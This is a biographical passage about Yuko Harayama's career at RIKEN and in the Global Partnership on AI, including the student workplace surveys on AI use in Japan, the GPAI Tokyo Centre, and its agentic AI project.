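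The 2019 principles are in one respect less cautious than the October 2016 draft from Harayama's board, which says that society should not force anyone to use AI and that people need a guarantee of this. The 2019 text calls for an "AI-Ready Society", in which everyone learns to use AI for work and life and companies plan on the assumption that they will use it. Its human-centric principle says that people must decide for themselves how to use AI, but does not say that they may choose not to use it.

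## What has she done at RIKEN and in the Global Partnership on AI?

Harayama left CSTI in 2018. She became an executive director of RIKEN on 1 April 2020, according to a RIKEN press release from that month (RIKEN, 2020). The career table printed with her RIKEN interview has no entry for the two years in between. *RIKEN appoints Dr. Yuko Harayama new Executive Director* (2020), a Swiss notice from Science & Technology Office Tokyo, says she had been serving on unnamed Japanese and international commissions. She was also on the board of the Global Young Academy, an association of early-career scientists, from 2015 to 2021. She probably had plenty of committee work between 2018 and 2020 but no main job.

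### RIKEN during the pandemic

She was responsible for international affairs, young researchers and diversity, according to NISO's biography. RIKEN had about 3,000 scientists, 822 of them from outside Japan, and a budget of about 95 billion yen. She arrived as the COVID-19 crisis was beginning in Japan. In *RIKEN researchers start imagining post-COVID future*, a Science|Business interview from her first weeks, she said her first discussion at RIKEN was about protecting the staff. She had to give up a planned tour of European partners and expected recruitment from abroad to suffer for several years.

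Her main aim abroad was for RIKEN to take a larger part in the European Union's research programme. In Research Professional News' *Riken network's newly appointed international director wants to boost collaboration*, she said that studying and working in Europe had opened her eyes to the opportunities. RIKEN had already opened a Brussels office in late 2018. Japan's government was also considering associate membership of Horizon Europe, the EU programme due to start in 2021, but the pandemic made early talks unlikely. How much more European work RIKEN gained during her two years is unknown.

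Harayama also said RIKEN planned to fund researchers who wanted to develop alternative visions of society after the pandemic. She wanted citizens to join the debate and hoped it would lead to some kind of guidelines, but there is no record of any. This resembles the thinking behind Society 5.0, but with more humility about what people can control. She said humans were "just one part of nature" and should not be arrogant enough to think they would dominate the virus.

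Much of RIKEN's diversity work began before Harayama's appointment. In *Message from the Director of the Diversity Promotion Office*, she writes that the office dates from the 2016 financial year and that its programme for developing women as research leaders began in 2018. In her foreword to RIKEN's *Interviews with Researchers* (2021), she promotes summer programmes for postgraduates and evening events where researchers from different fields could meet.

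She left RIKEN in March 2022 but was involved in a project that began the next month, in which RIKEN staff interviewed senior women scientists about how they had learned to run a laboratory. Adachi and Harayama (2023) explain in *女性研究管理職のキャリアパスに関するオーラルヒストリー* ("An oral history of the career paths of women research managers") that women held only 9.4% of RIKEN's leading research posts. Staff planned to record nine women for about an hour each, to encourage younger women and provide training material for new laboratory heads. Four interviews were online by September 2023.

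Harayama's interview is part of this series, and her co-author Emiko Adachi was one of the interviewers. The Elsevier Foundation, a publisher's charity, paid for the project, and Elsevier Foundation (2023) lists Harayama as one of the foundation's board members at a panel discussion in November 2022. The 2023 paper came too early to show whether the project helped any woman become a laboratory head.

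### How GPAI began

Harayama's work for GPAI began while she was at RIKEN. The idea for the partnership came from discussions among G7 innovation ministers in Canada in 2018, according to the GPAI Japan team's *Global Partnership on AI Future of Work Survey Report 2021 in Japan* (2022). The proposal went to the G7 summit in Biarritz in 2019, and 14 countries and the European Union launched the partnership in June 2020. Harayama was Japan's contact in the G7's innovation group in 2017, but there is no evidence that she helped devise GPAI.

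GPAI's purpose was to help put the OECD's principles on AI into practice. It was voluntary and could not impose rules. A council of ministers took the main decisions, and a steering committee of five government representatives and six others reviewed the work. Its experts belonged to four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD hosted the secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts.

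Harayama describes GPAI's first year in her preface to the GPAI Japan team's *GPAI Future of Work 2023* (2024). Its experts were proposing and running projects while governments were still setting up the organisation, whereas a new international organisation normally settles its structure and powers before it starts work. GPAI later adopted a formal process in which a working group proposed a project, the steering committee discussed it and the board approved it. In 2023, GPAI added an evaluation by a panel of experts.

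### The Future of Work group

Harayama co-chaired the group on work in 2020–2021 with Wilhelm Bauer, who headed an institute for industrial engineering at Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation. The group began with 27 experts from 15 countries. Harayama and Bauer said in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s work* that it would study how AI could make workers more productive and give them more power, while protecting the quality and safety of their jobs.

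The members included computer scientists, economists, lawyers, and people from Accenture and McKinsey. Harayama and Bauer emphasised that trade unions were represented, but they listed only one union official, from the German confederation, which is a small share for a group whose subject was workers.

The group first planned to collect real cases of companies using AI and to find the best AI-based methods for training workers. Later topics included bias, AI's effects on workers' health, and the delegation of decisions to machines. By March 2022 the group had three main projects, on workplace cases, bias, and a "living laboratory" for sharing experiments. Members other than Harayama led all three. As co-chair, she presumably coordinated the research more than she carried it out, though she became closely involved in the Japanese part of the workplace project.

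### Students as interviewers

For the workplace project, students interviewed organisations that were using AI. Students in countries including France, Italy and Canada did the first round, and Japan joined in 2021. Harayama was the "project owner" of the 2023 survey, and Arisa Ema, who had been on the AI advisory board with her, was the project manager.

| Survey year | Students | Cases | Industries |
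|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 11 interviews | 6 |
| 2023 | 29 | 28 AI applications (27 in another part of the report) | 12 |
| 2024 | 37 | 34 | 11 |

In 2021, the students chose the organisations and adapted the international questionnaire. The management team approached 23 organisations, and 11 agreed in the time available. Each student team held a preliminary meeting to learn how an organisation used AI, then interviewed its staff online. The organisation checked the write-up, and the team removed anything that would identify the organisation.

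The most common reason for using AI was a shortage of staff. All six services already in operation were meant to reduce somebody's workload. In nursing care, for example, AI monitored people and suggested care plans to managers who felt lonely making decisions alone. The care companies still wanted a manager to make the final decision, and worried that staff might depend on the AI too much. Other organisations were concerned about changes in job satisfaction and how to divide work between people and machines.

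The 2023 survey produced more surprising results. The students who visited small and medium-sized audit firms found almost no AI beyond software for reading scanned documents, because the firms lacked the money and the people to introduce it. Yet accountancy had a reputation in Japan as a job that AI would soon take over, and newspapers had widely reported an estimate that accounting clerks had a 99.8% chance of being replaced.

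Government subsidies were also important to the adoption of AI. Some local authorities had started using AI because a subsidy was available, and worried about paying for its upkeep afterwards. The team studying robots that talk to people in places such as nursing homes thought the robots would not spread without subsidies. In these cases, the number of organisations using AI is a poor measure of how useful they find it.

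By the 2024 survey, Masayo Fujimoto, a sociologist at Doshisha University who supervised many of the students, saw companies dividing into two groups. Some were learning about ethics and risk themselves, while others left those matters to their AI suppliers and focused on using AI more widely. Tokyo College's *GPAI Future of Work*, a record of a public event in March 2025, also includes her observation that AI was replacing professional roles traditionally held by women.

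These are useful leads, but the samples can't show how common any of this is in Japan. The students chose industries that interested them, and only willing organisations took part. In 2023, students at Toyo University sent out more than 100 requests, and did so more than twice, because fewer firms than expected had agreed. Companies willing to explain their AI to students are probably more comfortable with it than those that refuse.

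Ema made a similar point about the 2024 results, in which half the cases were "digital coworkers" that support people's thinking and 42% were "servant proxies" that replace it in services. She suggested that students had picked the kinds of systems they saw in the news. Comparisons between years are also weak because the mix of universities and industries changed.

The international project sought views from managers, developers, users and groups such as trade unions, because they may see the same system differently. The Japanese team could not interview any users or unions in 2021. This is a more important limitation, because its findings about job satisfaction and dependence came from organisations that were developing, providing or managing AI rather than from workers affected by it.

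### GPAI joins forces with the OECD

Since 2024, GPAI has worked in an integrated partnership with the OECD that brings together OECD members and GPAI countries. Harayama explained at the March 2025 event that the new GPAI had both projects it led from the top and "associated" projects that experts proposed. Projects had previously come mainly from the working groups, so the change may have given experts less influence over the central programme. Yoichi Iida, an official at Japan's communications ministry, said the integration had strengthened the foundation for GPAI's work.

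By Harayama's account, people at GPAI's 2022 summit in Tokyo were already somewhat dissatisfied with how it used its experts and wanted the assembly of all its experts to play its proper role. A new chair responded in 2023 with open meetings and workshops across the working groups, and in 2024 the assembly started its own project on the safety of generative AI. These changes addressed the complaint about procedure, but they don't show whether governments or companies used GPAI's results.

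In her 2024 preface, Harayama wrote that people were calling for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and that GPAI had been the forerunner of such a body. Both GPAI and the IPCC bring experts and governments together, but the IPCC's authority rests on reviewing a whole field of evidence, and the workplace surveys were much too small to give GPAI similar authority.

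### Why Japan wanted a centre in Tokyo

Japan's case for a third GPAI centre came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort that produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. When G7 leaders welcomed these in October 2023, they also asked ministers to do more joint projects with GPAI. Japan proposed the Tokyo Centre that December at a ministerial meeting in India. According to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*, the centre was to support projects that would give policymakers evidence on generative AI, as well as research in line with the G7 documents.

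The centre opened on 1 July 2024 with Harayama as secretary general. The job depends mostly on persuasion, as her OECD post did. It suited her experience, since she had co-chaired one of GPAI's expert groups and worked for both the OECD and the Japanese government.

Her first large event was a workshop in Tokyo on 28 and 29 May 2025. It had more than 170 participants from 41 countries, including 137 who came in person. Government agencies supplied 44% of them, and 12% came from Africa. The participants split into 12 groups across four themes and proposed several projects:

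- "living labs" to collect and share good examples of AI use, particularly in poorer countries;
- a detailed map of where international AI rules and standards agree or conflict, with exercises to test whether people could use it;
- voluntary standards and contract terms for sharing data across borders;
- a "Multicultural AI Consortium" to build datasets for neglected languages and develop tests of cultural safety;
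- a study of gaps in the tools for governing open-source AI.

The map of rules addresses the most practical problem, which is that a company following several frameworks may not know where they contradict each other. Language models learn mainly from languages with plenty of data, a deeper problem that the consortium addresses. A test of cultural safety would help only if the communities concerned had a real say in what it measured, and the proposal did include local communities and holders of traditional knowledge as partners.

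Harayama's centre reported the workshop's proposals to GPAI's members in Paris that June. The workshop was, in the centre's own assessment, the most substantial in the series. By November, the plans for 2026 included an associated project on multilingual and multicultural AI, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). So at least one idea had moved towards becoming a project, but there is no sign yet of a working consortium or finished datasets.

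The Tokyo Centre also took over the secretariat of the student surveys in 2025, under the name Student Communities Project. Ema's research group, Ema Laboratory, had run it until 2024. Harayama wants the project to connect students in different countries. By March 2025, a network linked Japan, Mexico and the United States. The project held an international-style gathering in January 2026 and a public meeting on its results in March 2026.

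On 15 and 16 January 2026, Harayama took part in the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI, which the Cabinet Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute hosted. She gave a talk, "AI for people and progress", on behalf of all three GPAI centres. According to NICT's *Report on Participation in the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI* (2026), she described their projects and their cooperation with AI safety institutes. The talk is better evidence of what the centres wanted to promote than of her personal opinions.

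### The agentic AI project

The centre's most important research so far is on agentic AI, systems that can carry out tasks with little human direction. NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) shows that the Tokyo Centre and the OECD secretariat were preparing this research by June 2025. That November, Harayama and Merve Hickok, an adviser to the centre, presented a plan to collect examples of how organisations used such systems. Other experts wanted the study to cover more countries and subjects.

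In June 2026, Harayama presented an analysis of interviews with companies and other organisations in various countries, and Hickok presented the project's research findings. These were results, unlike the workshop proposals, but NICT's description of the presentations does not include the findings or the number of organisations. Its accounts of the centre's meetings also do not mention any government or company that has changed its practice because of the work.

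### Her own views on AI

Harayama's most personal comments on AI come from outside GPAI, in an interview answer attributed to her in Toray's 2023 report. She calls generative AI an amazing source of knowledge that can organise more facts than people could ever look up, but she fears that its plausible answers will lead people to stop thinking. She wants people to keep their own standards for judging AI, and insists that it is a tool and that people innovate.

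At the March 2025 event, Ema asked Harayama to explain agentic AI. Harayama described a progression from assistants to agents that act on human commands to systems that approach full autonomy. She asked whether an AI could have agency as humans do, and said that people first had to consider how far they could stay in control. She called this an urgent issue.

In 2016 she limited the AI advisory board to technologies that were close at hand. Her rule may not have changed much, because by 2025 she thought autonomous AI was close at hand too. But autonomous AI raises a harder question than her centre's interviews can answer. Companies can usefully explain how they supervise the systems they have chosen to use, but their experience may not apply to more autonomous systems that nobody has used yet.

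### Other posts and honours

Harayama became co-chair of the Japanese Association for the Advancement of Science (JAAS) in 2022. She may have left that post, since a more recent Hiroshima University biography doesn't mention it. She is still on Toray's board, and has been a trustee of Yamaguchi University, responsible for research strategy, since 2024.

Besides holding the Légion d'honneur and the Neuchâtel doctorate, Harayama is an international fellow of Sweden's royal academy for engineering and a foundation fellow of the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific organisations. Japan's communications minister gave her an award in 2025.
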